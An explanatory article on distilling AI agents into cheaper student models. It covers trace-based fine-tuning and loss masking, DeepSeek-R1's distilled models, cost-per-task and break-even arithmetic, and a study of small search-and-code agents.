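# Distilling expensive AI agents into cheaper models: effects on cost, the spread of capability and competition between developers

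## What is copied when an agent is distilled

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Competitors can also distil those models using outputs they have bought, which has led to disputes between companies and between governments.

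Many of the teachers worth copying today are agents. A language model on its own takes in text, writes text and stops. As an agent, it acts in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a terminal and reading the results before it acts again. The harness is the software that passes the model's actions to the tools and returns the results. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives the formula agent = model + harness and notes that two products built on the same model can feel completely different because their harnesses differ. The raw material for agent distillation is the trace, the full record of one run. It contains the model's actions, what it observed after each, and its reasoning where that is visible. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives "transcript" and "trajectory" as other names for a trace.

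### One task and its trace

Suppose someone asks an agent how many minutes sunlight takes to reach Neptune. The agent can search the web and run code. An invented run might go like this:

| Step | History the model reads | Reasoning and action it writes | Observation the harness returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question | Neptune's average distance from the Sun is needed. Search for it in kilometres. | A web page giving 4.498 billion km |
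| 2 | The question and step 1 | Divide the distance by the speed of light. Run 4,498,000,000 / 299,792,458. | 15.0 |
| 3 | The question and steps 1–2 | Fifteen seconds cannot be right, since light needs about eight minutes just to reach Earth. The speed was in metres per second. Run 4,498,000,000 / 299,792.458. | 15,003.7 |
| 4 | The question and steps 1–3 | Convert seconds to minutes and answer: about 250 minutes. | None; the run ends |

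Each action depends on the history, which contains the question and every earlier action and observation. The harness carries out the action and adds it to the history with the resulting observation. The history grows with each step, so later actions also depend on any earlier mistakes.

### How the trace becomes training text

To train a student on this run, a developer joins the steps into one long text, with markers to show which parts the model wrote and which the tools returned. The student then goes through supervised fine-tuning: it reads the text up to some point and predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the training adjusts its parameters so that the token the teacher actually wrote becomes more probable. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, write down the loss, the quantity that training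 drives down. For a single trace it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(r_t, a_t \mid x, \tau_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the task and *T* the number of steps. At step *t* the teacher wrote the reasoning *r<sub>t</sub>* and the action *a<sub>t</sub>*. The symbol *τ<sub><t</sub>* is everything in the trace before that step, including observations, and *p<sub>θ</sub>* is the probability that the student, with parameters *θ*, assigns to what the teacher wrote, given all that came before. The logarithm turns this probability into a penalty. A token that the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Training averages the loss over all the traces.

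The observations appear only to the right of the bar. The student reads them, because step 3 makes no sense without the 15.0 that came before it, but the loss doesn't train it to predict them. Developers call this masking. In the Neptune run, the student is trained to write the search query and the division, but not to recite 4.498 billion km. Developers usually want this, because memorising one more distance helps a small model little, while learning to look up distances and compute with them lets it answer questions about Uranus too. *ReToolSQL* (2026) gives the same reason in a related setting, training a model to query databases: without the mask, training would reward the model for memorising rows of a particular database.

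The convention is sensible, though few people had tested it. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on 50,000 terminal-use traces from DeepSeek-V3.2, once with the usual mask and once with the observations, about 45% of the tokens, included in the loss. After fine-tuning, the two 4-billion-parameter versions were about level on a benchmark of 89 terminal tasks, solving 4.5% and 4.4% on the first attempt. Both then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training adjusts it by their scores. Afterwards, the student that had trained on actions alone scored 5.6%, and the one that had also learned to predict the terminal's output scored 7.2%. Results for the 8-billion-parameter pair were more mixed. The masked version stayed ahead on first attempts, but the unmasked one solved more tasks when allowed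 sixteen tries, 24 against 21. These are small margins on a small benchmark, but they suggest that masking deprives the student of useful practice in predicting what a command will do, and that the disadvantage appears mainly when training continues.

### Four things called distillation

The term "distillation" predates AI agents and is now used more loosely than it was. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used it to mean training one model, the student, to match the probabilities that another, the teacher, assigns to the possible answers. They wanted to reduce running costs. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained networks, called an ensemble, gives better results than any single network, but every query has to pass through all of them. They therefore trained one network to reproduce the ensemble's probabilities, which contain more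 information than the right answer alone. For example, a good image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it considers that mistake many times more probable than mistaking the car for a carrot, and a student can learn from such ratios how the teacher generalises. In speech recognition, a single ordinary network classified 58.9% of audio frames correctly and an ensemble of ten classified 61.1%. The distilled network reached 60.8%, keeping more than 80% of the ensemble's gain while running one network instead of ten.

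A language model produces such a spread over its entire vocabulary at every token. Matching it requires the teacher's weights or an interface that exposes the full distribution, as well as a way to align the two models if they split text into tokens differently. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* states that this technical form is impossible through a commercial interface. That is right for practical purposes, though a little too strong. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers report that some models return probabilities for a handful of likely tokens, far short of the full distribution, while others return server errors.

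Most people now use "distillation" to mean fine-tuning a student model on a teacher's answers to a large set of prompts. The developer needs only the text of the answers, so ordinary paid access is enough, though the large developers' terms of service have long forbidden using that access to build competing models. The preferred term in Interconnects is "synthetic data". The student can also learn the teacher's intermediate steps if the answers show them.

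Visibility matters even more for training on traces. A customer who runs a closed model in their own harness sees every observation and every action, since the harness has to carry the actions out, but may not see the reasoning between them. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, explains that no setting returns the raw reasoning. The customer receives either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, and pays for the full reasoning in both cases. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes much the same policy. A trace bought from either company therefore contains every action (*a<sub>t</sub>* in the formula), but its reasoning (*r<sub>t</sub>*) is missing or paraphrased. The buyer can train on the actions alone, train on the summaries, or have another model write reasoning that fits the actions. A developer can see the raw reasoning if the teacher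 is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. For example, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the raw reasoning of its open-weight model, a feature its hosted models lack.

Finally, distillation can mean that the student attempts a task and the teacher scores the attempt, criticises it or supplies a better next step. Written grades and corrections require only paid access to the teacher. Scoring each of the student's tokens by the teacher's probabilities again requires the teacher's weights, or an interface that exposes those probabilities. Training on histories from the student's own attempts is called on-policy distillation, and it helps the student with the mistakes it actually makes.

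### What makes the teacher expensive

The cost of running an agent depends on how much text its model reads and writes before the task is finished. Reasoning and tool calls both add a lot. According to OpenAI, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response, billed as output, and an agent may reason again at every step. Each tool result also lengthens the history that the model has to process at the next step. In usage data that Anthropic published in June 2025, agents typically used about four times as many tokens as chats.

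Agents that search also use tokens on paths they abandon. *Deep Research*, a survey of such systems by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes some planners that wait for one result before writing the next query, and others that branch into several lines of inquiry, drop the poor ones and backtrack.

Repeated attempts can also raise an agent's success rate. An agent that solves a task 75% of the time will succeed at least once in three independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. This takes three runs instead of one, and it helps only if something, such as a test suite, can identify the run that worked. Where no such check exists, a vote can replace it. Kang and colleagues have their small agents draft eight candidate actions at each step, discard those whose code fails, and keep one whose result agrees with the most others. They do this with the students after distillation,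 so a cheap model can take on expensive behaviour of its own.

Teams of agents cost the most. Epoch AI, a research group, cites Claude Research, which runs several instances of the model in parallel. It used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as a simple chat, and it outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. Epoch attributes many such improvements to the extra tokens. A student that reached the same results in one pass would save nearly all of those extra tokens. In practice, the savings depend on both how many tokens the student needs and the price per token.

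### What a successful trace leaves out

If a teacher solves a hard problem in one of eight attempts and the developer keeps only the successful trace, the student trains on what looks like a success at the first try. The student still gains from the teacher's repeated attempts, which the operator paid for at run time, because they were used to choose its training data. If it learns to start where the successful attempt started, it may not need eight attempts of its own. But the training data leaves out the seven failures and the test used to distinguish them from the success. The student may go straight to the answer on a problem close to those in its training, but when it meets an unfamiliar one, it has seen no example of an approach that looked good and had to be given up.

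The same thing can happen inside a single trace. Removing the bad division from the Neptune run, along with the remark that fifteen seconds is impossible, leaves a text that is entirely correct but no longer shows anyone catching an error. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, warn that a collection of clean successes can lose this behaviour. In their running example, a coding agent replaces an outdated function throughout a repository, finds from the full test suite that it has broken something else, rolls the change back, and writes a small wrapper instead. The order of work (reproduce the fault, edit locally, test widely, undo what fails) can be reused in many repositories, unlike the final patch, which fits only one.

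If the mistakes are kept, the loss as written trains the student to imitate every action, including the bad division. Luo and colleagues give a version with a weight *w<sub>t</sub>* in front of each step's term. Setting the weight to zero at step 2 leaves the error in the history, where step 3 can respond to it, without training the student to make it. Developers must first identify the faulty steps, which takes more checking than looking at the final answer, and many will settle for the simpler check. Kang and colleagues collected one trace per question and dropped those that ended in a wrong answer, a rule that would keep the whole Neptune run. Such a filter preserves recoveries within successful runs but loses the runs that never recovered.

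Filtering the teacher's data cannot add situations the teacher never encountered. The student will make its own errors and then face histories unlike any in the training data, which is the main argument for on-policy methods. A stronger teacher also does not guarantee better training data. Interconnects notes many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs made the student worse.

Some of what a trace omits can reach the student by another route. Luo and colleagues classify agent distillation by whether the teacher's knowledge ends up in the student's parameters, in reusable artifacts (such as a written procedure or a script the student can call), or in the harness, as rules for routing, checking and retrying. Their definition excludes help that lasts for only one episode, such as a worked example placed once in a prompt, but it is still broader than common usage, in which distillation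 changes only the parameters. The lesson of the Neptune run could take any of the three forms: a trained tendency to compare results with known magnitudes, a note on units that the student retrieves before calculating, or a harness that reruns any calculation whose units do not match. The form also affects the cost of running the student. A lesson in the parameters can spare the student later steps, while a harness rule that requires eight attempts and a test makes the operator pay for eight attempts every time.

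## DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini: what a smaller model saves per task

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, along with six smaller models distilled from it. The company published its method and the scores for every size, so readers can compare how much ability the smaller models lose.

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, fine-tuned open-weight models, including four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, on 800,000 samples generated by R1. They used only supervised fine-tuning, although they expected reinforcement learning to raise the scores substantially. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, so each reasoning sample was a question, a long passage of reasoning and one answer, with no tool results in between. Such a trace has a single step in the loss formula that Kang and colleagues use for agents. The results are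 therefore a baseline for the agent cases, where the student must also choose actions and respond to their results.

AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four answer options each. With one attempt per question, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
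|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much a student loses depends heavily on the test. Even the smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH-500, but it scores 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. This is probably because GPQA requires a lot of scientific knowledge, which a small model has less room to store and which samples of reasoning mostly don't supply. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that OpenAI's small models also often do worse on tasks that involve recalling many facts. Its author would be "pretty surprised" if a student a hundred times smaller than its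 teacher kept the same broad set of abilities.

The 32B student also saves less arithmetic than its size suggests. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, a design called mixture of experts, while the student uses all its parameters every time. The student therefore does only about 14% less arithmetic per token, though it needs about a twentieth of the memory and so can run on much cheaper hardware. The 7B student does about a fifth of R1's arithmetic per token, but it scores 24 points lower than R1 on AIME.

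An operator can recover some of the lost accuracy with repeated attempts. When Guo and colleagues took the most common answer among 64 attempts, the 7B student's AIME score rose from 55.5% to 83.3%, above R1's 79.8% for a single attempt. But generating 64 answers with the 7B model takes about twelve times as much arithmetic as generating one answer of the same length with R1.

Distillation still produced a better small model than the main alternative, reinforcement learning alone. Guo and colleagues also trained the 32B base model with only reinforcement learning, for more than 10,000 steps. It scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, compared with 72.6% and 62.1% for the distilled version. Epoch AI estimates that the distilled model needed only about 4 billion tokens of text, which would be an average of 5,000 for each of the 800,000 samples.

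Those long samples also affect the running cost. On a set of 2024 mathematics contests, R1 generated an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering, generated an average of 711 tokens in total. A student model trained to reason from R1's samples will probably produce long outputs too.

### Developers' own small models

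Most small models that people pay for come from developers who publish much less about their training. OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on the same day in August 2025. At launch, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-5 mini cost a fifth as much, at $0.25 and $2.

The difference in ability was modest. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, Epoch AI gives GPT-5 150.0 and GPT-5 mini 145.6, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. That gap is about half the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months later and which scores 158.2. Human voters comparing the two models directly preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. That figure probably understates the difference, since many everyday requests don't need the larger model's extra ability, and Epoch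 AI points to benchmarks on which the mini models do quite a bit worse. The gap was wider in the next generation, with GPT-5.4 scoring 156.1 on the ECI and GPT-5.4 mini 148.7.

OpenAI has not said whether it distilled GPT-5 mini from GPT-5. Epoch AI assumes that it did, and infers from the speed of the mini models that they may have several times fewer parameters than the full-size models. Both guesses are reasonable, but if OpenAI also improved the training data or the architecture, some of the saving comes from those improvements rather than from distillation.

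Meta's models from autumn 2026 are a more extreme case, with measured costs. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full as the company's most capable models. Muse Ember followed four weeks later. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) describes it as built for "the work agents repeat all day", such as tool calls, coding subtasks and extracting information from documents. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines results from a set of evaluations, including many agent tasks, into an Intelligence Index, and also publishes the average cost per task. Its *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports that Muse Wonder scored 44 at $6.95 per task and Muse Ember scored 36 at $0.14. Ember scored eight points lower at about a fiftieth of the cost.

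Ember does as well as Wonder on some work. Both scored 68.1% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, when Artificial Analysis ran it. Meta lists 37.8 for Ember on what appears to be the same test, so the two figures must have been scored differently. Ember's weak point is again knowledge. It answered 21.1% of questions correctly on a test of factual recall, the lowest of the comparable models, mostly because it declined to answer 64%. For an agent with a search engine, declining is better than giving a confident wrong answer, because the agent can then look up the missing fact.

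It is uncertain whether Ember was distilled. TrustList's *Muse Ember*, an entry in a software directory, relays a statement by Meta that Ember is the first model trained using Muse Wonder Full, but Meta has not disclosed how Wonder Full was used. Ember was distilled if Wonder Full wrote traces for it to imitate or graded its attempts, but not if Wonder Full only wrote test problems or filtered web pages. If Wonder Full was the teacher, the comparison with Wonder understates how much was lost. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reports an index score of 56 for Wonder Full at its October launch, which would put Ember about 20 points below it.

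### Why token prices mislead

Developers advertise a price per token, but an operator cares about cost per task, which is the total spent to complete a task, including failed attempts. The two move roughly together for a chatbot that answers in a single response, but they can diverge for an agent, mainly because it rereads its growing history at every step.

Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of *s* tokens and each step adds *d* tokens of actions and observations. Over *n* steps, the model reads a total of

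$$R = ns + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,d$$

tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. With a 5,000-token prompt and 2,000 tokens added per step, a 20-step run reads 480,000 tokens and a 40-step run reads 1.76 million, or 3.7 times as many. If a student costs a quarter as much per token but wanders for twice as many steps, nearly all of its price advantage on input is gone.

Providers reduce this cost by caching, which means they store the work of processing text the model has already read and charge less when the model rereads it. Ember's price is $0.10 per million tokens for new input and $0.004 for cached input, one twenty-fifth as much. In a run of *n* steps, the model rereads an average token about *n*/2 times, so at that discount rereading costs more than first reading once a run passes about 50 steps. If cached input cost a tenth as much as new input, this would happen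 after about 20 steps. Very long histories can also raise the price per token. TrustList reports that Ember's rates triple once a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens.

Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, has the same index score as Ember (36) and the same prices for new input and output, but it costs $0.41 per task, compared with $0.14 for Ember. According to Artificial Analysis, Ember costs less because it uses roughly a third as many output tokens and because its cached input, which makes up most of the cost in the agent evaluations, is 60% cheaper.

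Cost per task also varies within a single model, because developers let users choose how much effort it puts into reasoning. In the results that Meta reproduces from Artificial Analysis, Haiku 5.5 scores 24.6 at $0.09 per task on its lowest listed setting and 36.2 at $0.41 on its highest, with the same price per token. A new version can also raise the cost per task without a change in token prices. Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated in July that Muse Spark 1.1, an earlier Meta model, cost about $0.26 per task. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) reported that the next version performed better as an agent but cost more per task. By September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put version 1.3 at $0.55, with Meta's token prices unchanged from the previous release. The doubling is approximate because the firm revises its index from time to time.

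Retries also add to the cost. If the operator can detect failures and the attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average. A student that costs $0.10 per run and succeeds 60% of the time would then cost about $0.17 per success. This figure is optimistic because real attempts are not independent, and a student that fails a task once will often fail it again. The success rate also depends on the harness. Haiku 5.5 solved 32.8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a terminal, when Artificial Analysis ran it, while Meta reports 39.2% in the best published harness.

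Some costs don't shrink with the model. A search provider charges the same for a query whichever model sends it. Ten searches at one cent each (an invented price) would cost $0.10, which is most of what Ember costs for an average task on the index. As the student gets cheaper, these fees make up a larger share of the total cost, and they rise if the student searches more to make up for its poor memory.

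### When a student pays for itself

A developer pays for distillation up front and breaks even only once the student has done enough work to recover that cost. The following example uses illustrative amounts, with a teacher that costs twenty times as much as the student. That gap is smaller than the one between Muse Wonder and Muse Ember but plausible for agents more generally. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk about Artificial Analysis's tests, reports that coding agents running the leading models of the time cost over $4 per task, while a cheap alternative cost under $0.50.

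Suppose a teacher run costs $2 and a student run costs $0.10. The developer wants 10,000 usable traces, but only half of the teacher's runs produce one, so it pays $40,000 for 20,000 runs. Training costs another $10,000. If the student then replaces the teacher on every task and does the work equally well, the developer saves $1.90 per task and recovers its $50,000 after about 26,300 tasks.

Few students are that good, so suppose this one succeeds on 60% of tasks, and the operator detects every failure and hands the task to the teacher. The operator pays $0.10 for the student on every task and $2 for the teacher on 40% of them, so the expected cost per task is $0.10 + 0.4 × $2 = $0.90. The saving falls to $1.10 per task, and break-even rises to about 45,500 tasks.

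In general, let *T* be the cost of a teacher run, *S* the cost of a student run and *p* the student's success rate. With the fallback, a task costs *S* + (1 − *p*)*T* on average, where the teacher alone would cost *T*. The saving is the difference:

$$T - \big[S + (1-p)\,T\big] = pT - S$$

The arrangement saves money only if *S* is less than *pT*, that is, if the student's cost is below its success rate times the teacher's cost. Dividing the initial outlay by the saving gives the number of tasks needed to break even:

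| Student's success rate | Expected cost per task | Saving per task | Tasks to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.10 | $1.90 | 26,300 |
| 60% | $0.90 | $1.10 | 45,500 |
| 30% | $1.50 | $0.50 | 100,000 |
| 10% | $1.90 | $0.10 | 500,000 |
| 5% | $2.00 | $0.00 | never |

A cheap student can be worth trying first even if it fails most tasks. If an attempt costs $0.10 with the student and $2 with the teacher, any success rate above 5% lowers the running cost, though a student near that level would take a very long time to recover its training cost. If checking the result also costs money, the operator has to add that to *S*. A check that costs $0.50 per task, perhaps a few minutes of someone's time, would cut the saving at a 60% success rate from $1.10 to $0.60.

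The calculation overstates the savings by assuming that every teacher run costs $2. The tasks that the student fails are probably harder and take the teacher more steps. Suppose the teacher costs $3 on the 40% of tasks that the student fails and $1.33 on the rest, which still averages $2. The expected cost with the fallback is then $0.10 + 0.4 × $3 = $1.30, and break-even rises from 45,500 tasks to about 71,400. The *T* in the condition should therefore be the teacher's average cost on the tasks that the student can solve, which are likely to be cheaper.

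Undetected failures do more damage, and they make the accounts look better. Suppose the check misses a quarter of the student's failures, so that 10% of all tasks end with a wrong result that nobody notices. The teacher now takes over only 30% of tasks, and the expected bill drops from $0.90 to $0.70. An operator who looks only at spending would conclude that the system had improved. If each unnoticed error eventually costs *L*, and *u* is the share of tasks that end this way, the true saving is

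$$pT - S - u\,(L - T)$$

The last term subtracts the harm of the errors and gives back the teacher runs that the operator did not pay for. With *u* at 10% and *L* at $5, the saving is $0.80 per task and break-even comes at 62,500 tasks. At *L* = $13, the saving is zero. Above that, the student loses money on every task, however cheap it is to run. Thirteen dollars is not much for a wrong figure in a contract or a bug that reaches customers, and so distillation suits work where a test or a database can catch mistakes, like much of coding. (The formula assumes that the teacher makes no unnoticed errors itself. If it does, *u* should count only the student's additional ones.)

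The developer also has limited time to break even. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's March 2026 generation, scores 146.2 on the ECI, slightly above the 145.6 of GPT-5 mini from the previous August. At that pace, a smaller model would catch up with the student in a little over seven months, so the student would have to handle about 200 tasks a day to reach the break-even point of 45,500 in time. The more demanding comparison may be with a small model already on sale. If the developer could rent one as good as its student for $0.14 per task, distilling would save only four cents a task, and the developer would need 1.25 million tasks to recover the same $50,000.

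## A search-and-code agent copied into models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

DeepSeek's smaller students lost much more on science questions than on easy mathematics, and none of them could look anything up. Kang and colleagues gave their students tools, reasoning that a model too small to store many facts or do arithmetic reliably may still be able to learn when to search and when to compute.

The paper's example is a question about what $100 invested in Apple shares in 2010 would be worth by 2020. A student trained on written reasoning learns to divide the 2020 share price by the 2010 price and multiply by 100. It then has to recall both prices, which a model with half a billion parameters has probably never stored, and do the division one token at a time. It will tend to write down a plausible price and confidently give a wrong answer.

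A student trained on agent traces learns to write a search for each price and then a line of code. If the searches return $7.60 and $75, the code computes 100 / 7.60 × 75 and prints 986.84. The student only has to pick which two numbers to search for and what calculation to run. It can still get this wrong, for example by using one price that is adjusted for share splits and one that isn't, which makes the answer useless even though the arithmetic is correct.

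### Two thousand traces and eight tests

The teacher was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the students were the 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B models of the same family. The teacher worked through 1,000 hard questions from HotPotQA, which require linking two facts, and 2,000 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. It wrote its actions as Python code, which could call a search function covering a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Kang and colleagues discarded the traces with wrong answers, which left about 2,000. Training was cheap because they fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters and went through the data twice on four GPUs.

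For comparison, they trained the same students on the teacher's written reasoning, without actions. Another version of these students also received passages retrieved from Wikipedia in both training and testing.

Four of the eight tests are factual. HotPotQA, Bamboogle and 2WikiMultiHopQA require two linked facts, and MuSiQue requires three. The other four are mathematical: MATH-500, GSM-Hard (arithmetic with large numbers), AIME and OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Only HotPotQA and MATH-500 resemble the training questions. The average scores over all eight tests, in per cent, were:

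| Version of the student | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reasoning only | 11.0 | 20.3 | 29.2 | 33.2 |
| Untrained, with tools | 1.8 | 7.9 | 21.2 | 36.5 |
| Trained on reasoning text | 13.6 | 21.2 | 27.7 | 33.5 |
| Trained on reasoning text, with retrieved passages | 15.9 | 24.6 | 28.5 | 32.1 |
| Trained on agent traces | 19.2 | 28.0 | 33.6 | 39.9 |
| Agent traces with first-thought prefix | 19.9 | 29.1 | 34.4 | 42.3 |
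| The same, choosing among eight actions at each step | 21.9 | 30.5 | 36.6 | 42.6 |

The teacher itself averaged 39.5% when it only reasoned and 46.0% with tools.

Training on reasoning text improved these students very little, and the 3B model got slightly worse. Alibaba had already trained the Qwen2.5 models heavily on mathematical reasoning, so another 2,000 examples may have added little. The smaller models did learn something new from the agent traces. Given tools but no training, the 1.5B model often wrote code that was wrong or that the harness could not parse, and it scored 7.9%, compared with 28.0% after training on the traces. At 7B, more of the improvement came from the tools. The untrained 7B model with tools already beat the one trained on reasoning text, and training on the traces raised its score by about three more points.

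Retrieved passages worked less well than a search tool, because retrieval happens only once, before the reasoning starts. When a question involves several linked facts, a model often can't search properly until it knows the first one. On MuSiQue, the 7B student with retrieved passages answered 6.6% of questions correctly, while the 7B agent answered 19.6% even without the two additions in the last rows of the table.

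### The first-thought prefix

The teacher was worse at mathematics when it worked as an agent. On the harder MATH problems in the training set, it solved 71.1% by ordinary step-by-step reasoning but only 58.4% as an agent. Kang and colleagues noticed that step-by-step answers tend to begin with a plan ("To solve this problem, we need to identify..."), while the agent tends to start by announcing a calculation and running it.

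Their remedy changes how the teacher's trace begins. The teacher first answers the question with step-by-step reasoning, and the developer keeps only the first step. The teacher then starts again as an agent, with that step as the beginning of its first thought. It completes the thought, writes an action, reads the result and continues as usual. The student trains on this trace and doesn't need to be given a first step when it runs.

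The prefix raised the teacher's success rate on the harder problems to 67.1%. At the success rates Kang and colleagues report, the 3,000 questions would yield about 2,110 usable traces instead of 1,960, so the students may have gained a little from extra data as well as from better openings. The prefix raised the average score by 2.4 points for the 7B student and by about one point or less for the others.

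The prefix can also cause errors. It encourages the student to state facts in its opening thought, and the student then doesn't look them up. One test question asks who founded the city where the founder of geometry lived. A student trained without the prefix searched for the founder of geometry, found Euclid of Alexandria, and got from there to Alexander the Great. A student trained with it named Euclid from memory and searched for where he had lived. The search returned Euclid, Ohio, and the student answered Moses Cleaveland. Euclid was correct, but because the student skipped the first search, it missed the page that mentioned Alexandria.

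### Choosing among eight actions

The second addition, self-consistent action generation, is the vote among eight draft actions mentioned earlier. At each step of a run, the student writes the drafts with some randomness so that they differ, and the harness keeps one that runs without error and gives the most common output. For example, if one of four drafts fails, one returns 12 and two return 15, the student continues with one that returned 15.

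This raised the average by 2.0 points at 0.5B, 1.4 at 1.5B and 2.2 at 3B, but by only about 0.4 at 7B. The smallest models write the most broken code, so they have the most to gain from a filter that removes it. The largest single improvement was on AIME, where the 3B student's score doubled from 7 of 90 problems (7.8%) to 14 (15.6%). With so few problems solved, chance could account for a good part of that gain.

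The student writes eight drafts for every one it uses. Eight drafts from a 0.5B model take about as much arithmetic as one from a 4B model. Writing them in parallel limits the delay, and the model's parameters still need little memory, which matters on a phone. Executing all eight to find the most common result is acceptable only when the actions are harmless, such as division, and not when they include sending payments.

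### Does a student match one two to four times its size?

Kang and colleagues claim that their agents match or beat reasoning-only models two to four times larger. The overall average scores support this, although the 0.5B agent only narrowly beat the 1.5B reasoning student, 21.9% to 21.2%. The 7B agent beat the 32B teacher when the teacher reasoned without tools, 42.6% to 39.5%, but not when the teacher had tools.

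Averaging the factual and mathematical tests separately gives a different picture:

| Agent and larger reasoning-only model | Factual tests: agent / larger model | Mathematical tests: agent / larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B and 1.5B | 23.6 / 16.5 | 20.3 / 26.1 |
| 1.5B and 3B | 30.5 / 23.2 | 30.6 / 32.3 |
| 3B and 7B | 36.2 / 27.9 | 37.1 / 39.2 |
| 7B and 32B (the teacher) | 43.6 / 35.8 | 41.8 / 43.3 |

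In every pair, the agent scores clearly higher on factual questions and lower on mathematics. Most of the gap in mathematics comes from MATH-500, where the agent is always 11 to 12 points behind. On the olympiad-level tests, the 3B and 7B agents score slightly higher than the larger models. The claim is therefore sound for questions that need looking up but doubtful for ordinary mathematics.

Some MATH-500 problems call for an exact expression that code doesn't naturally produce. Asked for the arcsine of −1/2 in radians, the 3B agent correctly calculated −0.5236 but then wrote the exact value as 5π/6. Plain reasoning gave the right answer, −π/6. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly improve a student's core reasoning.

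The comparison also favours the agents in two ways. First, they could search Wikipedia, while the larger models answered from memory. When given retrieved passages, the 1.5B reasoning student scores 24.6% and overtakes the 0.5B agent, though the 1.5B and 3B agents still beat the larger models they are compared with. Second, the agents had eight drafts per step, while the reasoning students had only one answer. Without the eight drafts, the 0.5B agent falls to 19.9%, below the 1.5B reasoning student, but the other three agents keep their leads. With the eight drafts, each agent does more computation per token of its final answer than the larger model it is meant to replace. When Kang and colleagues gave the 3B reasoning student the same number of attempts and chose its answer by vote, it extended its lead over the 3B agent on MATH but remained behind on AIME, and it gained little on factual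 questions.

Without the extra drafts, the 3B agent generates about as many tokens as a reasoning student of the same size. It writes more on factual questions, because it searches several times, and slightly less in mathematics, because a loop in code replaces written arithmetic. It also has to read the search results. Searches cost almost nothing in this experiment because the Wikipedia copy was local. With a paid search provider, eight drafts per step could multiply the search bill by up to eight, unless the harness detects repeated queries. Search bills may also be higher for better students, since the larger ones searched more often. The smaller ones tended to stick with the first document they found, even when it lacked the answer.

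All of these results come from one family of models and one teacher. The choice of teacher can matter a great deal. Tang and Zhao note in *SmartAD* that some teacher traces are too hard for a small student to learn from.

### Recording a team of agents

The traces in that experiment came from a single agent. In multi-agent distillation, several agents divide up a task, and the developer merges the records of their work into one text for training a single student. In *Chain-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models that switch between roles and tools within a single run. According to Shi and colleagues, that project kept 16,433 traces after filtering, about eight times as many as Kang and colleagues used. Its models used 84.6% fewer tokens than conventional multi-agent systems, according to a summary of *Chain-of-Agents*.

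*O-Researcher* (2026), a later system from the same company, the Chinese phone maker OPPO, writes long research reports. A planner splits a question into independent subtasks, different models research them in parallel by searching the web and reading pages, and a summariser combines the findings. The OPPO AI Agent Team then joins all the traces end to end, with tags marking each subtask, so that the student model trains on what looks like the work of one thorough researcher going through a list.

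The team generated three candidate traces for each of 5,000 questions. It rejected any trace with fewer than ten reasoning steps, fewer than five tool actions or more than 64,000 tokens. A language model then picked the best of the remaining traces, and people checked samples. This left just over 3,500 examples, which the team used to fine-tune Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct before a round of reinforcement learning.

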